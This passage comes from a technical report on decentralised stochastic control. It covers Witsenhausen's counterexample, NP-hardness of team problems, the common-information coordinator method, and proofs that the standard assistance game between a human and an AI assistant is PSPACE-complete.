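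Witsenhausen beat it with a rule that signals. The first controller moves every positive $x_0$ to $+5$ and every negative one to $-5$, so the second has to work out only which of two values it is looking at. The cost is about 0.404. Zhu and Başar give a variant that one can check by hand, with $+4$ and $-4$ as the two values. The average size of $x_0$ is $5\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.99$, so the first controller's effort costs

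$$0.04 \times (4^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 3.99 + 25) \approx 0.363.$$

The second controller subtracts 4 if its reading is positive and adds 4 if it is negative. It errs only when the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which is so rare that it adds less than 0.011 to the cost. The total cost is below 0.3742, well under half the best linear cost.

Later researchers added more steps, so that the first controller rounds $x_0$ to one of several values, and then gave the steps a slight slope. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) lists the successive records. The cost fell to 0.190 with two steps on each side of zero, and to 0.1673 in a 2001 solution. In 2008 Ho called that solution the numerical optimum and reported a belief that nobody could improve on it. Mehmetoglu and colleagues reached 0.166923 with five steps, and Tseng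 reported 0.166897 in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019). The best known cost is thus about 0.1669, and the cost of the person-by-person optimal linear rules is nearly six times as high.

Nobody has a formula for the optimal rules at these parameters, and Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved that no ordinary formula exists. They first found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. For $\sigma$ up to 1/2, linear rules are optimal at any positive $k$. For $\sigma = 5$, their equations put the boundary at $k \approx 1.98$, about ten times the standard value. Below the boundary, no optimal rule for the first controller is "tame", a technical term for a broad family of functions that includes everything made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Under an optimal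 rule, the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_0$ does not converge as $x_0$ grows. A staircase with finitely many straight steps therefore cannot be exactly optimal, although the theorem does not imply that it is far from optimal.

Longer chains cause further problems, even if planners consider only linear signalling. With three controllers and similar parameters, Zhu and Başar found three local minima. In one the first controller does nearly all the work, in another the last one does, and in the third the first two share the signalling. The third has the lowest objective value, about 0.90, but it is the best of the three only when the variance of $x_0$ is between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either end of that range, the best plan changes abruptly.

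Linear rules can still be optimal under nonclassical information. Mahajan and Yüksel compare Witsenhausen's problem with one that has the same two controllers and the same information flow, except that the second controller must estimate the original $x_0$ instead of $x_1$. Linear rules are optimal in this version, probably because rounding no longer helps. In Witsenhausen's version, the second controller needs to know only where the first one put the state, so the first can choose places that are easy to tell apart. When the second controller has to recover $x_0$ itself, rounding removes detail it needs.

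### Teams with finite tables

The assistance games in this report have finite lists of states and actions, so results for discrete teams are more relevant. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, define the static version. Each of two agents sees a number between 1 and $N$ and picks one of $M$ actions based on that number alone. All pairs of numbers are equally likely, and a table gives the cost of every combination of numbers and actions. Deciding whether some pair of rules keeps the total cost within a given bound is NP-complete, even with four actions, costs of only 0 or 1, and a bound of 0. Tsitsiklis later recounted, in *Complexity Theoretic Aspects of Problems in Control Theory*, that he and Michael Athans showed in 1985 that the static team problem remains NP-hard in a special case from decentralised detection, where separate sensors watch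 for the same event.

A colouring puzzle shows why the team problem is hard. Given a network of $N$ points, some of them joined by lines, it is NP-complete to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This becomes a team problem in the same way as the tiling puzzle of the previous section. Each agent names a colour for a randomly chosen point, and the pair receives a penalty of 1 if their answers clash. Here, however, the input lists every point of the network, so a pair of rules is short enough to check in polynomial time. This puts the problem in NP, below NEXP.

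Neither agent in the colouring game can signal, because both act once and neither sees what the other did. The team is static and therefore partially nested, yet its decision problem is still NP-complete. Partial nestedness guarantees an easy problem only when combined with LQG structure. It removes signalling, but the agents' choices still have to fit together across everything each might see. Convexity made this tractable for Radner's teams, but a finite table isn't convex. Lall's *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts the same two results, Radner's linear rules for the Gaussian case and NP-hardness for the general case.

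A smooth cost is not enough to replace convexity. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied the case where observations and actions can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and the cost cannot change faster than its inputs do. They proved that an algorithm can get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, with one polynomial for all such costs, if and only if P equals NP. Tsitsiklis notes that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples of the cost function provide enough information, so the difficulty lies in computing rules that work well together.

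The 1986 paper also proves that the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem, in which $x_0$ and the noise take finitely many whole-number values with arbitrary probabilities, is NP-complete. The proof penalizes second-stage errors so heavily that the second controller must always cancel $x_1$ exactly. The first controller therefore has to shift the starting values so that no two of them can produce the same noisy reading. The limit on how much it can shift them lets it leave some values unchanged and move the others up or down by one. Choosing which to move amounts to solving a matching problem in which a collection of three-element sets must be split into three groups, so that no two sets in the same group overlap and the first group covers every element.

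Even approximating the optimum can be NP-hard. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) constructs cases with $n$ equally likely starting values and at most $n^2$ equally likely noise values, in which it is NP-hard to find rules whose cost is within a factor of $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. For Witsenhausen's original Gaussian problem, however, Lu and Li report that Grover, Park and Sahai approximated the optimal cost to within a constant factor at all parameter values. The discrete hardness thus depends on the freedom to choose awkward distributions, and Tsitsiklis warns that it may reflect the discretised problem more than the one Witsenhausen posed. This caution matters less for an assistance game given as a table, because the discrete problem is then the one to be solved.

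### Where the standard assistance game belongs

We can classify the standard assistance game by treating each player at each step as a separate decision maker. When they act, both the human and the assistant know the states so far and all past actions, and the human also knows $\theta$. The assistant's action affects what the human sees next, but the human already knows everything the assistant knew, so this influence satisfies Ho and Chu's condition, partial nestedness. Each player's influence on its own later observations also satisfies it, since both remember everything. But the human's action affects what the assistant sees next, and the assistant does not know $\theta$, so partial nestedness fails. A game of two or more steps is therefore nonclassical, and signalling remains worthwhile.

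The failure has the same form in Witsenhausen's problem, where the first controller acts on $x_0$ and the second observes the result but not $x_0$.

The condition has to hold whatever policies the players follow, so it isn't enough that under some policies the human reveals $\theta$ and the assistant then knows all that the human knew. The cook reveals $\theta$ by opening with a tomato only if the plan reserves that opening for soup. Under a plan that opens with a tomato for both recipes, the assistant would learn nothing about $\theta$ from seeing it. Mahajan and colleagues give this dependence of one member's information on another's policy as a more precise mark of a nonclassical structure.

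The assistance game has two advantages over Witsenhausen's problem. The assistant sees the human's action without noise. Knowledge is also nested in the other direction, because at every step the human knows everything the assistant knows. Witsenhausen's first controller never sees the second one's reading, and neither agent in the colouring game knows which point the other was shown. In an assistance game, a human who knows the agreed policies can work out the assistant's current beliefs about $\theta$ and, if its policy is deterministic, its next action.

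Ho and Chu's theorem does not use this reversed nesting. It requires that when one member's action affects what another observes, the second member also knows what the first knew. It also requires Gaussian variables and a quadratic cost, which a finite assistance game lacks. If the game is easier than a general Dec-POMDP, the explanation has to come from a different argument, in which an imaginary coordinator plans for both players using only the history they can both see.

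## How can two planners be replaced by one who knows only what both know?

Two agents who have seen different things usually hold different beliefs, so neither agent's belief can guide them both. But they have some knowledge in common, and if each correctly works out what to believe from that knowledge alone, they always reach the same belief. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses this shared belief to turn a problem with several planners into a POMDP with one, a method called the common-information approach.

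They introduce it with a problem that has only one decision. Each of two agents sees a public bit and a private bit, then chooses between two actions. An agent's policy must name an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ policies and there are 256 pairs. What the agents would do if the public bit were 0 has no effect on what happens when it is 1, so a planner can solve the two cases separately. Within each case, an agent needs only a rule that maps its private bit to an action. Each agent has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs per case, so the planner evaluates 32 pairs in total instead of 256.

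### The coordinator

In a longer problem, the agents' knowledge at each step $t$ splits in the same way. The common information $c_t$ is what both agents know, and the private information $x_1$ or $x_2$ is whatever else each agent knows. An imaginary coordinator sees only the common information. It gives each agent a prescription, which is a function from that agent's private information to an action, such as "send if you have a message, otherwise wait." If the coordinator chose the actions itself, they couldn't depend on what only one agent knows.

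*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) explains why the coordinator has to choose functions rather than actions. A single calculation can settle what both agents do only if both can carry it out, so it has to start from something they both know. If it then chose actions directly, it would ignore everything the agents know privately.

The coordinator does not have to exist. Its calculations use only common information, so each agent can do them itself, without exchanging messages. The agents only need to agree in advance on how to break ties.

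### Why the coordinator loses nothing

Every pair of policies has a coordinator policy with the same value, and vice versa.

Suppose first that we have a pair of policies, each of which maps common and private information to an action. Once the common information is fixed, each policy becomes a function from private information to actions, and the coordinator can prescribe that function. For example, suppose Alice's policy is to send any message she has unless Bob sent one at the previous step. The coordinator prescribes "wait" to Alice if Bob sent one, and "send if you have a message" otherwise.

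Given a coordinator policy, each agent works out what the coordinator would prescribe and does it. The coordinator's choice may also depend on its own earlier prescriptions, but the agents can reconstruct these, because the first prescriptions depend only on the initial common information, the next ones depend on those and on what has become public since, and so on. This works as long as the agents never forget any common information.

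If the outcome of every chance event is fixed in advance, including the starting state and all the noise, the agents start with the same information and take the same first actions with or without the coordinator. This leads to the same next state and the same new information, and so on to the last step. The rewards are therefore identical in every possible run, so the values, which are expected rewards, are equal too. A planner who finds the best coordinator policy has therefore found an optimal policy pair.

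### The coordinator's belief

The coordinator is a single planner with a perfect memory and an incomplete view of the world, so it faces a POMDP. Its actions are pairs of prescriptions, and its observations are whatever becomes public at each step. The hidden state consists of the world state and both agents' private information, because the agents' next actions depend on what they privately know. The coordinator's belief is

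$$b_t(s, x_1, x_2) = \Pr(s, x_1, x_2 \mid c_t, \text{earlier prescriptions}).$$

Suppose the coordinator issues prescriptions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and $z$ then becomes public. The coordinator rules out every combination of state and private information that could not have produced $z$ under those prescriptions. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, then applies the transition probabilities to get its next belief, $b'$. The dynamic programme works backwards from the last step, as in any POMDP:

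$$V_t(b) = \max_{\varphi_1, \varphi_2} \Big[ \sum_{s, x_1, x_2} b(s, x_1, x_2)\, R\big(s, \varphi_1(x_1), \varphi_2(x_2)\big) + \sum_z \Pr(z \mid b, \varphi_1, \varphi_2)\, V_{t+1}(b') \Big].$$

The only difference from the usual equation is that the maximum is over pairs of functions. Existing POMDP algorithms can solve it.

The dynamic programme also shows that an agent can act optimally using only the coordinator's belief and its own private information, however long the common history is. Nayyar and colleagues note that this can't be proved by improving one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed. If Bob's policy depends on every detail of the common history, Alice's best response may have to depend on those details too. The coordinator avoids this problem by choosing both agents' rules together.

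### Two steps on a shared channel

*Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) studies a longer version of Alice and Bob's channel problem. Each agent can store one message. At the start, Alice has a message with probability 0.3 and Bob has one with probability 0.6, independently. After each step, new messages arrive with the same probabilities, and an agent whose store is full loses the new one. If only one agent sends, its message gets through, but if both send, the messages collide and stay in their stores. Each agent sees its own store and, after each step, who sent. Suppose there are only two steps and the agents earn 1 for every message that gets through.

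Each agent has one private bit, which is whether it has a message. Two actions and two private facts would normally allow four prescriptions, but an agent with no message can't send. That leaves "wait" and "send if you have a message", so the coordinator has four pairs to choose from. Its belief comes down to two numbers, the probability $p$ that Alice has a message and the probability $q$ that Bob does. At the last step the best it can do is

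$$V_2(p, q) = \max\{\,p,\; q,\; p + q - 2pq\,\},$$

where the three options are to let only Alice send, only Bob, or both.

At the first step the coordinator's belief is $(0.3, 0.6)$. Suppose it lets only Bob send. Any message he had gets through, so he has one at the second step only if a new one arrives, which happens with probability 0.6. Alice waits, so she has no message only if she had none before and none arrives. The probability that she has one rises to $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.51$, and the new belief is $(0.51, 0.6)$.

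If the coordinator lets both send, the new belief depends on whether their messages collide. At the start, the probability that neither has a message is 0.28, that only Alice does is 0.12, that only Bob does is 0.42, and that both do is 0.18. A collision happens only when both have a message, and both messages then stay in store, so the new belief is $(1, 1)$. After any other outcome, both stores are empty until new messages arrive, so the belief returns to $(0.3, 0.6)$.

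| Who may send first | Expected reward at step 1 | Belief at step 2 | Expected reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | (0.51, 0.84) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Alice | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.84) | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Bob | 0.6 | (0.51, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.54 | (1, 1) with probability 0.18, otherwise (0.3, 0.6) | 0.672 | 1.212 |

The best plan is for both to send at the first step, although letting Bob send alone would earn more at that step. After a collision, both agents know that both have messages, so one of them can then send and be certain to succeed. The dynamic programme thus accounts for the value of signalling without any special provision for it. The advantage is small and depends on the horizon. With the same arrival rates, an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.99, Arabneydi and Mahajan found that Bob alone should send first.

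The calculation takes 24 evaluations, four at the start and four at each of the five possible second-step beliefs. A direct search through policies would have to cover 1,024 pairs. An agent with a message makes one decision at the first step and one at the second step for each of the four possible records of who sent, so each agent has $2^5 = 32$ policies.

### Partial history sharing

Nayyar and colleagues call the information structure that their method needs partial history sharing. The conditions, including a bound that later papers build into the definition, are:

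1. Common information only accumulates. Whatever becomes public stays public, and both agents remember it.
2. An agent's next private information depends only on its present private information, its action and its new observation, minus anything that it makes public. The rule for what to keep and what to share is fixed in advance.
3. The number of values that an agent's private information can take stays below a fixed bound, however long the problem lasts.

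Without the first condition, the coordinator would forget things and could not update its belief from one step to the next. Without the second, an agent's private memory could depend on the common history, so the hidden state would have to include that history and would grow at every step.

Mahajan and Mannan note that the third condition is needed only for infinite horizons, where it keeps the coordinator's belief over the same set of possibilities at every step. Without it, the reduction to a POMDP is still valid for a finite horizon, but may be useless for computation because the POMDP can be enormous.

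Sometimes a problem meets the conditions only after the agents discard some of what they know. Alice could remember whether she had a message at each past step, but that private record would keep growing. For a similar channel, Mahajan and Mannan show that an agent loses nothing by forgetting all but the present contents of its store, if messages arrive independently at the two agents. If Alice's and Bob's messages tended to arrive together, Alice's old records could help her guess what Bob has, so the argument for discarding them would fail.

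### Where the cost goes

A prescription names an action for every private fact the agent might know. An agent with $m$ possible private facts and $k$ actions therefore has $k^m$ prescriptions. If the two agents have $m_1$ and $m_2$ possible facts and $k_1$ and $k_2$ actions, the coordinator chooses among

$$k_1^{m_1} \cdot k_2^{m_2}$$

pairs at each step, and the number of hidden states is $m_1 m_2$ times the number of world states. With three actions and four private facts, each agent has 81 prescriptions and there are 6,561 pairs. With ten private facts, there are about 3.5 billion pairs.

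The saving can still be large. In *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014) give a two-step example in which each agent has two actions and sees a new public bit and a new private bit at each step. There are $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) pairs of policies. At the second step, each agent's two private bits have four possible values, so each agent has 16 prescriptions and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator compares these pairs for each of 64 combinations of public bits and earlier prescriptions, which takes $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ evaluations, and the first step adds only 32 more.

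The coordinator must then solve the resulting POMDP, which can be difficult. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) applies the approach to retailers that decide when to share information about their stock. Its algorithm comes close to the optimum only when there are few retailers, modest limits on inventory and few possible levels of demand.

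When the agents share nothing, their private information is their whole observation history and the saving disappears. In the earlier example with two actions and two observations, an agent has 16 possible histories at step 5, which gives it $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ prescriptions, and the number of hidden states is 256 times the number of world states. Over the five steps, the number of ways to choose one agent's prescriptions is

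$$2^1 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 2^4 \cdot 2^8 \cdot 2^{16} = 2^{31},$$

which is exactly the number of policies the agent had to begin with. The coordinator has restated the problem without making it any smaller. A better algorithm could not avoid this in every case, because Bernstein and colleagues proved that the original problem is NEXP-hard.

### Planners who see nothing

The designer's approach, an older method that Witsenhausen developed in 1973, also uses a single planner. This planner, the designer, settles everything before play begins and observes nothing afterwards. For each step, the designer has to choose rules that cover all of the agents' information, common and private. In the one-decision problem with a public bit, the designer has to compare all 256 pairs of policies because it can't wait to see the bit.

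The coordinator and the designer differ most when the agents share everything they observe. The coordinator's belief is then an ordinary POMDP belief about the world state, and its prescriptions are plain actions. The designer must still track a probability distribution over the state and the entire history of observations. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing, like the designer, and its belief at each step depends only on the prescriptions it has already chosen.

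Planning is not always hard for a coordinator who observes nothing. If the agents share no information and each can remember only a few things, the coordinator's plan is a short list of prescriptions, and an algorithm can check its value in polynomial time. The planning problem is therefore in NP, like the POMDPs without observations that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied.

Many recent exact algorithms for Dec-POMDPs follow the designer's approach. They work with an occupancy state, a probability distribution over the hidden state and both agents' histories, given the plan so far. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that the current occupancy state and the agents' next decision rules determine the expected reward and the next occupancy state, and credits Dibangoye and colleagues with a similar 2016 result for Dec-POMDPs. Garrido-Merchán (2026),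 in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the result as an exact reduction to a deterministic MDP. The MDP is deterministic because the planner sees none of the random outcomes, so it can calculate in advance how the distribution will change.

The two methods can also be combined. In *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023), the planner sees public observations and uses them to update the occupancy state, which makes that state much like the coordinator's belief. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that a version of the occupancy state is also sufficient when the planner chooses the agents' moves one after another.

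Even so, the histories keep growing. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) report in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* that leading methods group histories together or keep only a window of recent observations, but can handle only short windows. They instead give each agent a fixed number of memory states and improve one agent's policy at a time. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time but guarantees only a local optimum.

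### Does private information stay small?

The coordinator approach therefore suggests testing any assistance game by asking how the number of private facts each player might know grows with the size of the game and the horizon. There are three main possibilities.

- The number has a fixed bound. The number of prescriptions is then polynomial in the number of actions, and a planner can write the coordinator's problem out as a POMDP of manageable size.
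- The number is polynomial in the size of the tables. There may be exponentially many prescriptions, but each is a list of only polynomial length. A planner can try them one at a time in the same memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. It cannot be NEXP-hard unless PSPACE equals NEXP.
- The number grows exponentially. Even one prescription may then be exponentially long, and the coordinator gives no better general guarantee than NEXP.

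The tiling game in Bernstein and colleagues' proof belongs to the last group. Each agent privately knows its own square, and the number of squares can be exponential in the size of the game's tables. When the agents name their tiles, a prescription must assign a tile to every square, so the coordinator would have to write out a complete tiling.

A problem that passes the test can still be hard, because even a POMDP with no private information is PSPACE-complete, and one that fails may still be tractable if the agents can discard most of what they know, as Alice and Bob can. The standard assistance game passes because the human's only private information is $\theta$, which has the same list of possible values at every step.

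## How much easier is the standard assistance game?

In the standard assistance game, the human's only private information is $\theta$ and the assistant has none. The coordinator therefore gives the assistant a single action, $a_A$, and the human a prescription, $\delta$, that names an action for each possible preference. In the kitchen example, it might tell the assistant to prepare meat, and the human to prepare bread if they want a sandwich or a tomato if they want soup.

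Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to prove the main theorem of their 2016 paper. For every standard assistance game, there is a POMDP with

$$|S| \cdot |\Theta|$$

hidden states in which a single planner can match the value of any policy pair. By the equivalence that Nayyar and colleagues proved, the best policy for the POMDP gives an optimal policy pair for the game. With 64 tallies and two recipes, the kitchen has 128 hidden states, however long the game lasts, because the hidden state contains no private histories.

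### What each assumption contributes

Four of the six assumptions limit the number of hidden states. The state is public and actions are visible (assumptions 1 and 2), so the whole history of play is common information and the assistant has no private information. The preference is static (assumption 3), so the human doesn't build up a private record of past preferences. There is only one private fact (assumption 4), so the human's prescription depends on $\theta$ alone.

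The players need the other two assumptions to carry out the coordinator's plan. Each player works out the coordinator's belief independently, so they need a common prior (assumption 5) to reach the same answer. They also need to agree on the plan in advance (assumption 6), so that the assistant knows which prescription the human is following. The reduction therefore treats both players as programmable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the solutions could help train people to be better teachers.

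The assistant knows exactly what the coordinator knows, so they have the same belief about $\theta$. The theorem therefore implies that there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and this belief, and the human's action depends only on these and $\theta$. Neither player needs to remember how the game reached that point.

The human does need to keep track of the assistant's belief. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for the stronger claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and $\theta$, but the corollary does not support this. Suppose there is one state and four equally likely preferences. At each step the human presses one of two buttons and the assistant names a preference, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant is right. Two presses can identify $\theta$ if the second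 can depend on what the first revealed. But a human who looks only at the state and $\theta$ must choose both presses in the same way. If the human presses the same button twice, two candidates remain and the assistant is right half the time. If the human presses at random for some preferences, the assistant's chance of being right after two presses is at most 5/8.

### A belief that can only shrink

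The coordinator's belief is unusually simple in this game. When the human takes an action, the coordinator rules out every preference for which the prescription named a different one. The next state reveals nothing further, because the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. If $C$ is the set of preferences that were still possible, the new set is

$$C_{a_H} = \{\theta \in C : \delta(\theta) = a_H\}.$$

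The preferences in this set keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior after conditioning on the starting state. The coordinator therefore only has to remember which preferences are left. With ten recipes there are 1,023 possible sets, whereas the belief in a general POMDP can keep taking new values indefinitely.

The difficulty lies in the number of actions that the coordinator can choose from. There are $|\mathcal{A}_H|^{|\Theta|}$ prescriptions for the human, so the POMDP has

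$$|\mathcal{A}_H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |\mathcal{A}_A|$$

actions. With four human actions and ten preferences, there are 1,048,576 prescriptions. With four assistant actions as well, the coordinator has 4,194,304 actions at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the POMDP has a much larger action space than the game and may still be very hard to solve.

The standard game is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that POMDP planning is in PSPACE, but that result doesn't directly apply here because it assumes that the input lists every action. Listing every action in the coordinator's POMDP would take exponentially more space than the original game. There appears to be no published proof that the standard game is PSPACE-complete, so full proofs of membership and hardness follow.

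### Why polynomial memory is enough

A planner can avoid writing out the POMDP by generating prescriptions one at a time. Fix a starting state $s_0$ and let $p(\theta)$ be the prior probability of $s_0$ and $\theta$ together. Let $W_t(s, C)$ be the most that the pair can earn from step $t$ onwards when the state is $s$ and $C$ is the set of remaining preferences, with each preference weighted by $p(\theta)$. Then

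$$W_t(s, C) = \max_{a_A,\, \delta} \Big[ \sum_{\theta \in C} p(\theta)\, R(s, \delta(\theta), a_A; \theta) + \sum_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)\, W_{t+1}(s', C_{a_H}) \Big],$$

where $W$ is zero for an empty set and after the last step. The value of the game is the sum of $W_1(s_0, \Theta)$ over the starting states.

In the two-step kitchen, each recipe has a weight of 1/2. If the human's first action signals the recipe, it splits the set of recipes in two, and each half contributes 1/2, for a total of 1. If the prescription is bread for both recipes, the set stays whole and the total is only 1/2.

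The formula gives an algorithm that follows one public history at a time. At each step, it stores the current state, the set $C$, the prescription and assistant action it is trying, a running total, and the best total so far. To get $W_{t+1}$ for one human action and one next state, it computes the number one level down, adds it to the running total, and erases what it stored on that lower level. With ten preferences and four human actions, a prescription takes 20 bits. A game of 100 steps therefore needs only 2,000 bits for prescriptions, although the algorithm may work through $2^{2000}$ combinations of them along a single history. The totals also stay short enough to store, because each term multiplies at most one table entry per step. The algorithm therefore needs memory polynomial in the size of the game, and comparing its result with a threshold $K$ answers the planning question.

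A planner with more memory can save time by keeping a table of $W_t(s, C)$ for every state and every set. The running time then grows with the product of the horizon, the square of the number of states, the number of assistant actions and roughly $(|\mathcal{A}_H| + 1)^{|\Theta|}$, the number of ways to choose a set and a prescription for it. For ten recipes and four human actions, this last factor is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. It does not depend on the horizon, so the standard game can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of preferences.

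The shrinking belief also makes games that never end easier to solve. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* showed that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable even when later rewards are discounted, but this result does not apply to the standard assistance game. If the starting state is known, the coordinator is always in one of $|S| \cdot 2^{|\Theta|}$ situations, each made up of a state and a set of preferences, and it always knows which one. Its problem is an ordinary MDP with exponentially many states, so an algorithm can solve the discounted version exactly in exponential time.

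### Why the game is still as hard as a POMDP

To show that the standard game is PSPACE-hard, we can reduce a standard PSPACE-complete problem to it. That problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example is

$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\; (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2),$$

which asserts that for every value of $x_1$ there is a value of $x_2$ that makes both clauses true. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The example is true, because $x_2$ can always take the opposite value to $x_1$. In a longer formula, "for every" and "there is" can alternate many times, and the right value for each "there is" variable may depend on all the values before it.

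Given such a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, we build an assistance game. We can assume the first variable is a "for every" variable, since otherwise we can add an unused one at the front.

1. Chance picks one clause uniformly at random as $\theta$, which only the human sees. It also sets the first variable to true or false with equal probability.
2. The public state shows which variable has just received a value, and what that value is. It doesn't show any earlier values.
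3. The human either claims or passes. A claim ends the game. It pays 1 if the literal that has just become true is in clause $\theta$, and $-1$ if it is not.
4. If the human passes, the next variable gets a value. The assistant chooses it for a "there is" variable, and a fair coin decides it for a "for every" variable. Passing after the last variable ends the game with a reward of 0.

The game has $2n + 1$ states, $m$ preferences, two actions for each player and a horizon of $n$ steps, so a program can write out the game's tables in polynomial time. The assistant picks its value at the same moment that the human claims or passes, as the standard game requires. All six assumptions hold. The total reward in any run is at most 1, and the value of the game is 1 if and only if the formula is true.

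Suppose first that the formula is true. Then some strategy for the "there is" variables makes every clause true, however the coin lands. The assistant has seen all the earlier values, so it can follow this strategy. The human passes until a literal in clause $\theta$ becomes true and then claims. This always happens because the strategy makes every clause true, so the human always makes a correct claim and the value is 1.

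Suppose that some pair of policies has a value of 1. We can assume the policies are deterministic. Every possible run must then earn exactly 1, so the human always makes a correct claim eventually. Until then, the human only passes, so the assistant's choices depend only on the variables' values so far. These choices therefore form a strategy for setting the "there is" variables without knowing $\theta$. For any sequence of coin results, this strategy determines the other variables. Whichever clause is $\theta$, the run follows these values until the human makes a claim. The claim is correct, so the clause contains a true literal. This holds for every clause and every sequence of coin results, so the formula is true.

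Each time the human passes, the assistant can rule out the clauses for which the human would have claimed. But in a pair worth 1, those clauses are already true, so the assistant gains nothing by ignoring them. If the human always claims at the first opportunity, the set $C$ consists of the clauses that are not yet true. The belief therefore contains everything that still matters about the earlier variables, although the state includes only the latest one. With 400 clauses, there can be up to $2^{400}$ different sets $C$.

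Reordering the variables in the example makes the formula false and lowers its value. With the same two clauses, $\exists x_2\, \forall x_1$ requires a single value of $x_2$ that works for both values of $x_1$, and none exists. If the assistant makes $x_2$ true, the first clause is true, but the second is true only if the coin makes $x_1$ false. The value is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$. In general, the value is the largest expected fraction of clauses that the assistant can make true. If a formula with $m$ clauses and $u$ "for every" variables is false, the assistant fails on at least one clause for at least one sequence of coin results, so the value is at most $1 - 1/(m 2^u)$. The gap between this bound and 1 can be tiny, so the proof shows that finding the exact optimum is hard but does not show how hard it is to get close to it.

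*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) proves a closely related theorem about an assistant that helps a person with a hidden goal. The proof also reduces quantified Boolean formulas to the planning problem by making each clause a possible goal. In this model, however, the person follows a fixed policy, so the theorem is about computing a best response, and the effects of actions may depend on the goal. The theorem therefore doesn't carry over directly to a game in which the planner also chooses the human's policy and transitions cannot depend on $\theta$.

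Fern and Tadepalli call the problems in their proof "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. The same objection applies to the game above, because a human who can only claim or pass cannot tell the assistant which clause matters while the game is still going. The hardness result therefore shows that no algorithm can solve every standard game quickly unless P equals PSPACE, but it does not show that realistic games are hard.

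Moving from a general Dec-POMDP to the standard game therefore lowers the complexity of planning from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Under the six assumptions, the game is as hard as a POMDP in the worst case.

### Finding the human's move from the assistant's plan

Most of the coordinator's 4,194,304 actions in the example come from listing every possible prescription for the human. Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that a planner can skip this list, because the human knows everything the assistant knows. Once the assistant's plan is fixed, a short calculation gives the human's best action for each preference.

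They start from value iteration, a standard method for POMDPs that builds long plans out of shorter ones, beginning at the last step. In their version, a plan $\sigma = (a_A, v)$ gives the assistant's next action, $a_A$, and a function $v$ that says which shorter plan to follow after each possible human action. For every state and preference, the algorithm stores the value $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ that the pair will earn if the assistant follows $\sigma$. In this report's notation, the modified update is

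$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s; \theta) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)\; \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s', \theta).$$

Here the reward depends only on the state and the preference, as in Malik and colleagues' paper. If it also depended on the human's action, the reward term would move inside the maximum over $a_H$. The standard update includes the human's prescription in the plan and repeats the calculation for every prescription, instead of maximizing over $a_H$.

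The two updates lead to the same optimal value because the human's choices under different preferences do not interact once the assistant's plan is fixed. Let $f(\theta, a_H)$ be what the pair earns if the preference is $\theta$ and the human takes action $a_H$. Then

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, f(\theta, \delta(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a_H} f(\theta, a_H).$$

With four actions and ten preferences, computing the left side requires comparing 1,048,576 whole prescriptions, while computing the right side requires comparing only four actions for each preference, or 40 numbers in all.

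Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the human's choices under different preferences don't interact. An action reveals more if the human would have acted differently under other preferences, but what it reveals affects the reward only through the assistant's response, and the plan already specifies a response to every action. The planner accounts for signalling when it compares the assistant's plans.

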